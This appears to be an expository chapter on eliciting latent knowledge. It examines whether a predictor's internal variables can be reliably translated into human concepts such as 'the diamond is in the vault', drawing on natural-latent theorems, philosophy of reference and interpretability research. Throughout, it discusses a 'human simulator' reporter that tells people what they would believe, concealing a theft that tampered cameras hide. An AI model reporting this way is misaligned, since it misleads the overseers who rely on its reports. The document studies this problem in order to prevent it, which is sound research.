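A network trained only on video might still represent a theft well enough for someone to translate its variables into ours. The argument's second premise is that a correct translation exists. Christiano and colleagues supported this premise only with the intuition that two models that both predict well must both correspond to the world in some way. Others have since proved part of this, but for fewer concepts than the argument requires.

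### Questions the predictor's states cannot answer

Before the SmartVault report, Christiano described the problem in a simpler formalism, in which a *world model* has four parts. S is the set of possible states, each a whole history of events, such as a cat walking into a room and out again. P gives each state a prior probability. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O maps each state to the observation it would produce.

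Questions get their meaning from a function called Answer. It takes a question and a probability distribution over human states, and returns an answer such as "there was a cat until recently, but it has probably left". An idealised human who sees the observation ω works out how probable each state now is and applies the function:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

An AI system might receive the same videos but have different states S′, with its own prior P′ and observation function O′. After seeing ω, it has a probability distribution over S′, but Answer accepts only distributions over S. Suppose someone asks how many trees are in the garden, and the system classifies plants by a scheme that has no category for trees. Its states may describe every plant perfectly, but the formalism doesn't specify which plants to count.

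The direct approach is to add a translation map c from S′ to S:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

This is the direct translator again, and the formalism does not supply c. It does supply another map, which Christiano wrote as c*:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

The map c* follows the human simulator's route, from the system's state through the video to a viewer's conclusion. If someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, c gives a state with a hacked camera, while c* almost certainly gives one with a cat. Constructing c* requires only the two world models, so it exists whenever the human model allows for the observation. The existence of c is an extra assumption, which Christiano made explicitly.

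Even a correct c would lose information. If the system models bacteria and people don't, c has to discard the bacteria, and in human terms people fall ill at random. Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem but later thought it probably wasn't, because events that people have no concepts for matter only through their effects on things people do have concepts for. For instance, if tiny machines were biasing people's decisions, some events that should be random would be consistently skewed one way, and the system could report the skew without explaining the machines.

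### Christiano's repairs

Christiano considered several ways of obtaining c. One was to require that it preserve small changes. A situation with a hacked camera is close to others in which the hacking is slightly visible. The intended map sends all of these to states with a hacked camera, while c* jumps from "cat" to "hacked camera" as soon as a viewer could notice something. To use this, take a change *t* that people can describe, such as turning the camera a little to the left. Let f′ make that change to the system's states and f make it to human ones. Translating before or after the change should then give about the same result:

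c(f′(t, s′)) ≈ f(t, c(s′)).

De Blanc had imposed a similar condition on his corridor maps. f′ is hard to learn because someone has to know what turning the camera means for an unfamiliar state. The obvious way to find out is to compare what the camera would show before and after the turn, but that reintroduces c*. Christiano could not see how to make the idea work.

Another proposal was to have AI helpers add so many ingenious sensors that imitating a human's inference from all of them would be more complicated than translating. But a person who doesn't understand the sensors would have to trust the helpers' explanation of the readings. Christiano also found it odd to need new instruments to extract what a model already knows.

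These two proposals are ways of favouring c over c*, so they assume that a correct c exists. A third proposal would define what makes a map correct. It treats both models as descriptions of an unobserved real state S*, and translates from S′ to S* and then to S. This expresses the intuition behind the second premise as a diagram, but it is hard to turn into a procedure because nobody has a description of S* that is independent of every model.

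The most radical proposal was to do without c. If a patient carries a few unusual bacteria that will never cause symptoms, it isn't clear whether c should translate that state as "sick" or "not sick", and a better system would explain the situation. That seems right for borderline cases, but it doesn't help an owner who needs a yes or no answer about whether a diamond was stolen. Christiano called the ideas vaguely plausible but didn't get an algorithm from any of them.

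### When a concept must be a function of another model's variables

John Wentworth, who formulated the pointers problem, and David Lorell give the best formal support for the second premise in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations with different latent variables, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. For the SmartVault, Alice would be the viewer, with a concept such as "the diamond is in the room", and Bob would be the predictor.

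The observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a photograph or two periods of time. Alice and Bob have to agree on this division and on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about anything else. The theorem uses two conditions on a latent Λ.

*Mediation* means that Λ explains everything the two parts have in common. For someone who already knows Λ, seeing one part is no help in predicting the other:

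P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that either part is enough to determine Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant over patches of a photograph of it, because any patch of the frame shows the colour. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, the motions of molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in a distant chunk.

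The theorem is that if Bob's latent meets mediation and Alice's meets redundancy, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so these two quantities always agree. They also agree in Bob's model, because it gives the observations the same probabilities. Once Bob's latent is fixed at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. If each of them takes a particular value with probability *p*, both do with probability p × p. But they always agree, so that probability is also *p*, and p = p² only when *p* is 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves exactly one possible value for Alice's, and these pairs form the translation map.

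Conversely, if Alice wants a latent that explains what the two parts share and is certain to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it has to be a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₁ from X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is redundancy. If Bob's latent is natural too, each is a function of the other.

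The result holds approximately when both conditions have small errors. If each part alone leaves, on average, at most ε_red bits of uncertainty (conditional entropy) about Alice's latent, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within ε_med bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's on average.

### A thousand coin flips

Suppose Alice and Bob watch 1,000 flips of a coin without knowing that it lands heads 70% of the time. Alice's latent is the bias, the probability of heads. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the share of heads in 500 flips has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 0.02. Alice might estimate the bias at 0.70 from 352 heads in the first half and at 0.68 from 341 heads in the second.

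Bob's latent is the distance of the coin's centre of mass from its middle, which in his model determines how the coin tends to land. He has never thought about bias. To translate distance into bias, Alice needs a table that gives the coin's tendency for each distance. If Bob's latent were instead the full record of the first 500 flips, which also satisfies the mediation condition, she would count the heads and divide by 500. The two translations are very different, but both recover the bias to within about 0.02.

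Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, so measuring the error in bits requires a coarser concept. Wentworth and Lorell use whether most flips land heads, with two batches of 1,000 flips and every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips, so with batches of 500 the figures would be roughly 0.08 and 0.16 bits.

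A latent that doesn't translate is easy to build. Suppose Alice's latent is the bias together with the result of flip number 17. Mediation still holds, because knowing one extra flip from the first half does not make the two halves dependent. But flip 17 can't be recovered from the second half, so redundancy fails. If Bob's latent is the bias alone, no function of it can recover the flip. Part of Alice's latent therefore has no translation into Bob's, even though they predict the coin equally well.

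### How much error noise forces

The coin's bias is a less exact shared concept than it seems, and more flips do not fix this. A series of posts in 2026 explains why, using results in information theory from the 1970s. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) starts with a fair coin flip X₁ and its copy X₂, whose shared value is a perfect natural latent. If a new random flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits of information. But no quantity other than a constant can now be computed with certainty from each variable alone, so there is no longer an exact natural latent. Real-world observations are always somewhat noisy, so exact natural latents should be very rare.

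*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives a rule for how much error remains. Write I(A; B) for the information that A and B share, in bits, and I(A; B | C) for what they share once C is known. For any latent and any two observations,

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error, which is the information each part adds about Λ once the other is known, summed over both parts. The right side is the information in Λ beyond what the two parts share, plus the mediation error. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the parts share 0.531 bits, while the simplest latent that fully explains their connection, and so satisfies mediation exactly, carries 0.873 bits. Any such latent must therefore have a total redundancy error of at least 0.342 bits.

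In the coin example, each half of the run gives about half a bit less information about the bias than the whole run does, however long the run is. This is because adding the second half doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate. The difference is between knowing the bias to within 0.020 and to within 0.014, which would rarely matter in practice. Half a bit would matter much more for a yes-or-no question, whose answer contains at most one bit.

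This way of counting errors uses a weaker kind of redundancy than the theorem does, since it allows a latent to contain random noise. In August 2026, Lorell proved in *Redux: Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* that if any latent has a total error of *e* by the weaker measure, some function of the observations is a latent with a total error of at most C × e by the stricter one, where C is a constant. This holds for any pair of observations with finitely many values. An earlier proof with C = 9 contained a mistake. Lorell wrote the new proof with AI models in the proof-checking language Lean. It had C = 1,771, which others soon reduced to 96. They also showed that C cannot be lower than 1.948. With C at 96, a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the stricter error is at most 0.96 bits, so for now the result is more useful to theorists than to anyone building a reporter.

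### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem doesn't establish which concepts are natural latents. Wentworth proposed an answer, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) summarises as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. In the theorem's terms, the hypothesis would mean that everyday concepts such as "tree" and "diamond" come close to meeting mediation and redundancy over many parts of the world. This is an empirical claim that could be true of some concepts and false of others.

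Wentworth and Lorell's main evidence is that language works at all. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, far too few to single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so the baby must already have the concept or something close to it. They also point to recognisable concepts inside neural networks and to convergence between networks, though how far networks converge is disputed. They argue for natural latents in particular because a natural latent contains the least information that can explain what two parts of the world share. A system with limited capacity that predicts one part from the other will therefore tend to use it.

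The argument from babies is good evidence that people share concepts, but people also have similar brains, bodies and parents, so it is much weaker evidence about a network trained on video. *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis, arguing that which abstractions are worth having depends on the observer. Even the temperature example depends on how one divides the gas, since it works for chunks containing huge numbers of molecules but not for single molecules. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents can agree on some division of the world into parts. That seems reasonable for people and a predictor watching the same room, but less so for a system with very different senses.

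Direct tests of the hypothesis are also scarce. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026), which opens the series on noise, is sympathetic to the research programme but says that the hoped-for mature theory "mostly hasn't happened yet". General theorems about abstraction are hard even to state, so the series proves its sharpest results for variables with a joint normal distribution, while acknowledging that the real world isn't even approximately like that.

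Sam Eisenstat's *condensation*, a rival theory published in 2025, similarly proposes that there is roughly a right answer to which concepts are in a set of data. *Elementary condensation* explains its central claim: any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on those concepts. *Condensation and relevance* points out that this theory too starts by assuming that the agents agree about a few observable variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

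Machine-learning researchers study the related question of *identifiability*, which is whether training must recover the variables that generated the data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that one training method recovers them up to a linear transformation, provided they change over time in a statistically steady way with added noise. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) gives conditions under which comparing different classes of examples is enough to recover them. If two networks met the first paper's conditions, a matrix could translate one network's variables into the other's. Translating either network's variables into human terms would take a further step, unless the variables that generated the data happen to be the ones people use.

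### Why the theorem does not settle the SmartVault

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions, at least for the two chosen parts of the world. This is a demanding condition, since people want a powerful predictor because it predicts things they cannot. Even near-agreement is not always enough. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures*, imagine a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that it works and the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

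Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message. Bob's is empty, because in his model the two ends have practically nothing in common. Fifty bits of evidence, equivalent to 50 coin flips, would be enough to move either of them to the other's view, but their latents differ by a million bits. One reasonable reply is that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change one's concepts completely, as a single decisive experiment can do in a scientific field. But accepting this reply means giving up the hope that a small difference in predictions guarantees a small difference in concepts.

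A more serious difficulty for the SmartVault is that redundancy has to hold for the owner's concept, and it fails in the case the owner is worried about. In the viewer's three-node net, seeing the video leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty on average about whether the diamond is there. This is excellent by the theorem's measure, about a fifth of the error for the majority of 1,000 coin flips. But all of that uncertainty comes from videos that show the diamond, which may hide a theft. A human simulator that answers "yes" whenever the video shows the diamond leaves the same 0.011 bits. If two cameras both showed the same doctored picture, the theorem would guarantee a translation with at most about 0.023 bits of uncertainty, which the human simulator already achieves.

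The proof suggests the same conclusion. The map it constructs takes a value of Bob's latent, predicts what X₁ would look like given that value, and infers Alice's concept from the prediction. This is c* with an ideal viewer. When redundancy holds exactly, the answer is correct because the observations determine it and a hidden theft is impossible.

The theorem could help more if X₁ and X₂ were things no camera records. Suppose X₁ is what a jeweller would find on testing the stone, X₂ is the weight of the object on the pedestal, and people and the predictor agree about both. Either measurement might reveal a swap that fools every viewer, in which case "the real diamond is on the pedestal" would be redundant over the two. The predictor's latents would then have to determine whether the real diamond is there, provided they explain whatever the two measurements have in common. But a predictor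 trained only to predict video need not predict either measurement, and someone would have to check that people and the predictor agree about measurements nobody has made.

Even where the theorem applies, it proves that a map exists without showing how to find it. The theorem limits only how much information is missing, so Bob's latent might be a network's entire activation, and the function that recovers Alice's concept from it might be extremely complicated. Pimentel and colleagues' proof about BERT has the same limitation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents. Several maps may also fit the labelled examples people have.

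Vague and socially defined concepts raise a further doubt. When a person is slightly unwell, their temperature may suggest that they are sick and their appetite that they are not, so neither determines whether they are sick. Ownership is precise, but most of the things it concerns show no trace of it. A house looks the same whoever owns it, so "owner" fails redundancy over the house and the land registry. It comes much closer to satisfying it over the land registry and the tax records, because people copy the information from one to the other. Social concepts can become natural in this way because people act on them, but representing them would not help a predictor that observes only the house.

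### Would "noun" or "subject" qualify?

Nobody seems to have checked whether grammatical categories are natural latents. By the definitions, the answer depends on what X₁ and X₂ are.

Suppose the data are two large batches of sentences that contain the word "bread". Either batch will include phrases such as "the bread" and "some bread", which are enough to show that the word is a noun, so redundancy holds well. But mediation fails, because if the first batch is full of butter and ovens, the second probably is too, and knowing that "bread" is a noun doesn't explain why. "Noun" is therefore not a natural latent over these batches. However, the theorem requires only Bob's latent to satisfy mediation, so a language model that captures everything the two batches share would still have to determine the word's class.

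The theorem is consistent with probing results. A probe can recover the category "noun" from a network that divides words more finely, as LLaMA's 34 noun features seem to do, because the network's variables can determine whether a word is a noun even if knowing that it is a noun isn't enough to determine those variables. The theorem also allows the partial overlap that Michael and colleagues found between BERT's categories and those of linguists.

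Redundancy is weaker for a single occurrence of a word. In "they walk home", "they" is enough to show that "walk" is a verb. In "the walk", "the" shows that "walk" is a noun, but the words after "walk" may not.

"Subject" does worse, because it describes a word's role in one sentence, so there is no second batch to consult. English marks subjects mainly by word order and verb form. In "the dogs bark", both clues identify "dogs" as the subject. In "the dogs chased the cats", only word order does, because the verb would be the same whichever animals did the chasing. "Subject" therefore fails redundancy over those two clues in many ordinary sentences, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model's variables determine it. A model may represent subjects anyway, since knowing who chased whom helps to predict what comes next. Experiments can test whether a particular model does, and the probe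 that reached 0.84 on BERT's grammatical links suggests that a fairly good map can exist without the theorem's guarantee.

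## Why correct answers in training do not show correct translation

A map from a predictor's latent variables to a human concept can exist without anyone knowing what it is. The obvious way to look for one is to train a reporter on labelled examples and keep a map that fits them. The third premise of the argument is that the human simulator fits those labels as well as the direct translator does. The fourth is that no known training preference reliably selects the direct translator.

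### Four labelled scenes and one without a label

Imagine a predictor with only three latent variables, each 0 or 1. The first two, *a* and *b*, are equal when the diamond is in the room and differ when it is not. Neither on its own means anything to a person. The third, *v*, is 1 if the predicted video would convince a viewer that the diamond is in the room. A direct translator answers "yes" when *a* = *b*, and a human simulator answers "yes" when *v* = 1.

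| Scene | a | b | v | Viewer's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cleaner dusts the pedestal | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No | No |
| A thief plays the camera an old recording | 1 | 0 | 1 | None | No | Yes |

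Three such variables have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules for answering "yes" or "no". Only 2⁴ = 16 of them fit the four labels. Eight of those 16 answer "yes" to the fifth scene and eight answer "no".

More labels of the same kind would not help. Whenever viewers can tell what happened, *a* and *b* are equal exactly when *v* is 1, so further scenes would repeat the same four combinations. If viewers labeled the fifth scene, they would say "yes", and training would then reject the translator.

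The third premise therefore holds for any set of scenes that viewers understand. But showing that many rules fit the training data does not complete the argument, because the same is true for every learning system. Countless rules fit a set of labelled photographs of cats and dogs but disagree about the next photograph, yet image classifiers usually label it correctly. Training favours some rules over others, and the favoured rules often work on new cases. The fourth premise concerns whether training would favour translation.

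### When a reporter can choose what words mean

A version of this problem arises in logic, where a sentence is distinct from its *interpretation*, which fixes what each name refers to and which things each predicate applies to. One can think of a reporter as a dictionary that interprets human words as parts of the predictor's internal state. Training then searches for a dictionary that makes the viewers' answers true.

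Suppose the state contains three units, *p*, *q* and *r*. In the intended dictionary, "the diamond" names *p*, "the thief" names *r*, and "is in the vault" applies to *p* and *q*. So "the diamond is in the vault" is true and "the thief is in the vault" is false. If we exchange *p* and *r* throughout, "the diamond" names *r*, "the thief" names *p*, and "is in the vault" applies to *r* and *q*. Both sentences keep their truth values, as would any others built from these words. Truth under some interpretation, a kind of *model-theoretic truth*, is therefore easy to achieve.

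This exchange does no harm if the reporter makes it in every scene, because its answers would exactly match those of the intended dictionary, including "no" when the diamond is gone. The danger comes from dictionaries that vary with the scene. When the thief plays the old recording, a reporter with such a dictionary could first work out that a viewer would say "yes", and then choose a meaning for "is in the vault" that includes whatever "the diamond" names. It would give the same answer as a human simulator, even though that answer would be true by its own dictionary and it would have misreported nothing in the predictor's state.

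If the predictor has learned how people reason, a reporter could also reach the same answer by interpreting "the diamond is in the vault" as referring to the predictor's estimate of what viewers believe. The reporter would then be translating the wrong latent variable.

More labels and a preference for simple dictionaries can rule out dictionaries that match the training answers by accident, provided that the dictionary is fixed and viewers can label the scenes that distinguish the candidates. For example, if "diamond" points to a unit that merely tends to be active along with the right one, one will probably be active without the other in some later scene. These measures do not help with a dictionary that adjusts itself to what viewers would say.

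Correct answers in training are insufficient partly because only humans correct the reporter. A person translating between two languages can ask speakers of both, but the predictor gives no signal when a reporter misreads it. One proposed remedy is to train reporters on the work of interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute, so that a reporter learns to explain parts of the predictor as well as match answers about the vault. Those researchers could track each variable from when it first appears in training. The proposal borrows from theories of meaning in which a word's history helps determine what it refers to. For example, "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846. However, researchers cannot yet interpret most of a large network, and a reporter would copy their systematic mistakes.

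### Putnam and Quine

The logical version is based on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in *Meaning and the Moral Sciences* (1978), "Models and Reality" (1980) and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The argument relies partly on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, which implies that if no contradiction follows from a set of sentences in first-order logic, some interpretation makes them all true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*).

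Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of how anyone thinks of it. Realists want to say that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false. But if the theory is consistent, some interpretation makes it true, so realists have to explain why that interpretation is not the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents the result as a dilemma in which either a theory that passes every test could be false, or a word as clear as "cat" is massively indeterminate. Putnam thought both absurd. According to a paper by David Anderson that PhilPapers summarises, many critics missed that Putnam meant the argument as a *reductio*, an argument against realism on the grounds that it leads to an absurd result.

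W. V. O. Quine raised a related problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are such parts. Either translation fits everything the speaker says, provided the linguist adjusts the rest of the dictionary to suit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes this argument, about what single words refer to, from Quine's further argument that whole sentences also have rival translations.

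Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The SmartVault argument does not depend on a claim this strong, and Soames (2020), in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference*, calls Quine's theses among the most famous of the past fifty years but "by no means universally accepted". In the vault, one of the two answers is false, because the thief has the diamond, but the labels do not determine which translation is right.

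*Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005) separates two steps in the reasoning of Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson. The first is that people's use of a language fits indefinitely many accounts of what its words refer to. The second is that nothing except use determines reference. The first step resembles the third premise about reporters. The second has a weaker counterpart for neural networks. Quine's linguist could observe only the speaker's behaviour, including answers to questions, whereas researchers can read and change every activation in a network. They might hope that such experiments would single out the right translation.

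### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Correct answers in training show correct translation only if something restricts the maps that researchers may use to translate a model's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers first propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable. They then use an invertible function, called an *alignment map*, to rewrite a layer's activation as a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold that variable.

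In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. If the giver is the second, the algorithm outputs the first name. To test the network, researchers run it on this sentence and on another in which the first person gives the object. They copy the numbers for the variable from the second run into the first run's list, convert that list back into an activation and let the network finish. If the network carries out the algorithm, it should now output "Kristi". The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

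Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, some map will make essentially any algorithm for a task pass this test on any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room to compute the algorithm's steps in order.
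5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies heavily on the second condition, as did the earlier proof that BERT's activations contain as much grammatical information as the sentence. If every input has its own activation, a powerful enough map can in effect identify the input, run the algorithm and write the result into the new list. After a swap, it can convert the list into an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires, and the third condition ensures that such an activation exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

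The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train some. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and built the non-linear maps from reversible neural networks. On the task with names, the maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The maps could also align the algorithm with the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which do not learn the task even when fully trained. The theorem does not cover these results, because its fifth condition requires a network that succeeds at the task.

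The most telling experiment used small networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to compute

(A and B) or (B and C),

where A, B and C each state whether two inputs are equal. One algorithm computes the two "and" terms and then combines them. Another computes "A or C" and checks B separately. Both always give the same answer, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second. Linear maps, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, gave the right algorithm a nearly perfect score in each case and the wrong one about 0.75 and 0.65. With non-linear maps, the difference disappeared almost completely.

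This is an old problem with probes, which can learn a task themselves. Tests with random labels showed that probes could memorise a tag for each word, and tests with random networks show that alignment maps can carry out the algorithm themselves. Researchers had turned to interventions partly because a probe's score does not show whether a network uses what the probe finds. Sutter and colleagues conclude that interventions still require assumptions about how networks encode information. They add that the debate about how complex a probe should be was never settled.

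### What restricted maps can show

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the theorem is a stronger version of an older "triviality" argument. Putnam and John Searle had argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, even very simple objects carry out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under a contrived map, since the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that this explains much, because a good explanation should also let someone predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to allow such predictions.

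In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had appeared in the maps' training data. When they tested on new names, they could no longer align the algorithm to a randomly initialized network with 410 million parameters. On the trained version of that network, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the network that had learned the task from the one that had not, even with a powerful map.

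Linear maps also seem to reflect something real about the model. As the largest model learned the task, the maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range when the currency changes. Researchers still rely on linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts, describes locating variables with a learned orthogonal matrix, which is a linear map.

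This evidence has limits. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may compute part of the answer itself. The experimenters could run the test with new names because they knew the right answers. The corresponding test for a SmartVault reporter would need correctly labeled scenes with hidden thefts, which its owner doesn't have.

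### A preference for simple maps

Restricting reporters to linear maps is one way to prefer simple ones, but it can select the wrong reporter, as the table of scenes shows. Suppose someone trains an ordinary linear probe on the four labelled scenes, with the numbers (a, b, v) as its activation and all weights starting at zero. The first gradient step, with a step size of 1, gives weights of (0, 0, 1), so the probe reads only *v*.

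Further training changes the probe's weights but doesn't change its answer about the hidden theft. The weights on *a* and *b* are always equal, because the labelled scenes are symmetric in the two. The probe's total for the fifth scene is therefore exactly halfway between its totals for the first two, so if it answers "yes" to both of those, it must also answer "yes" to the fifth. The probe cannot learn the direct translator, because no weighted sum can test whether two numbers are equal.

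What the probe learns depends on how the predictor arranges its variables. If the predictor had a single variable for the diamond's presence, and *a* and *b* instead encoded what a viewer would conclude, the same probe would learn to translate, because the simplest probe gives whichever answer is easier to read from the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues consider a more general penalty on complexity. Training would minimise

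L + λK,

where L is the error on the labels, K measures the reporter's complexity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two reporters fit the labels equally well, the one with the smaller K wins. At first this seems to favour translation, because definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms should be shorter than a whole human model of the world.

But the definitions get longer as the predictor's ontology moves away from ours, while the human model does not get longer. The description lengths below are invented to show how the preference can reverse. No one has measured them for a real network.

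| What the predictor's variables describe | Direct translator (invented bits) | Human simulator (invented bits) | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds, thieves and cameras | 1,000 | 50,000 | Translator |
| Solid shapes and their movements | 6,000 | 50,000 | Translator |
| Molecules | 20,000 | 50,000 | Translator |
| Atoms | 45,000 | 50,000 | Translator |
| Physical fields | 90,000 | 50,000 | Simulator |

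Training a separate reporter for each question would shorten the translator, because it would need to define fewer concepts. If that halved its length to 45,000 bits, it would be the shorter reporter in the last row too, though one more step of mismatch could reverse the result again. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this physics example isn't realistic and that the world's finite complexity would eventually stop the translator from growing. They claim that other kinds of mismatch could lengthen the translator just as much, and that existing networks already seem complex enough to make a long translation plausible.

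The penalty on complexity is therefore least reliable where the mismatch is greatest. How serious this is depends on how long the correct translations are. Most of the documented mismatches have short ones. In Othello-GPT, for example, black and white can be computed from "mine" and "yours" with one multiplication. If translations are also short for powerful predictors, a preference for simplicity may be enough to select the correct one.

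### Other ways to favour the translator

Penalising computing time instead of complexity might also separate the two reporters, since a human simulator has to reason through a human model for every question, while a translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning. But in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, even a simple operation on many of them would take a lot of computation, and the scenes used in training may be easy for a human model to handle, so the translator could still be slower. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much less conclusive than their earlier ones, because a carefully chosen set of hard scenes might give the translator a lasting advantage in speed. They leave the idea open.

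"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses penalising reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late, such as the predicted video, which comes last. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. A simulator has to wait for the video, because a fake screen hiding the theft might rip and reveal it.

One counterexample is a cautious thief who first tampers with the camera so that viewers will never notice anything wrong, and who steals the diamond only if the tampering succeeds. After the tampering, the predictor has already computed what viewers will believe, but not yet whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could learn to say "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that viewers will think so. Here it would say "yes" before the predictor has computed whether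 the theft happens.

A translator also differs from a human simulator in that it works with only one predictor. If it tests whether node 38 equals node 187, it will produce nonsense when attached to a network whose nodes mean something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that outputs video, so one could penalise reporters that work with too many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This would add little complexity if the predictor is huge but easy to describe, like a simulation in which every atom obeys the same few laws.

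Finally, people could compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose the same tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes but is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks like a human simulator. False answers are harder to keep consistent under this comparison, because a reporter doesn't know which other scenes its answer will be compared with. But a reporter could still pass by working out which answers would look consistent to people and giving those.

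Several of these counterexamples need quite particular circumstances. A penalty that fails only for a thief with perfect foresight may still be worth having.

Training might also produce the translator with no special penalty, which Christiano and colleagues call plausible at first sight. Other areas of machine learning give this some support, since networks there often generalise much better than their training data alone would guarantee. The support is indirect because those successes mostly concern questions whose answers researchers could check, and a translator and a human simulator give the same answers to such questions.

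### Can a finite set of easy cases be enough?

A more ambitious argument aims to show that no automatic method could guarantee correct translation from limited data. It defines an *automated ontology identifier* as a procedure that takes a predictor and labelled answers from an "easy set" of cases, which people can judge perfectly, and produces a reporter with two properties:

- Safety: the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
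- Generalisation: it correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

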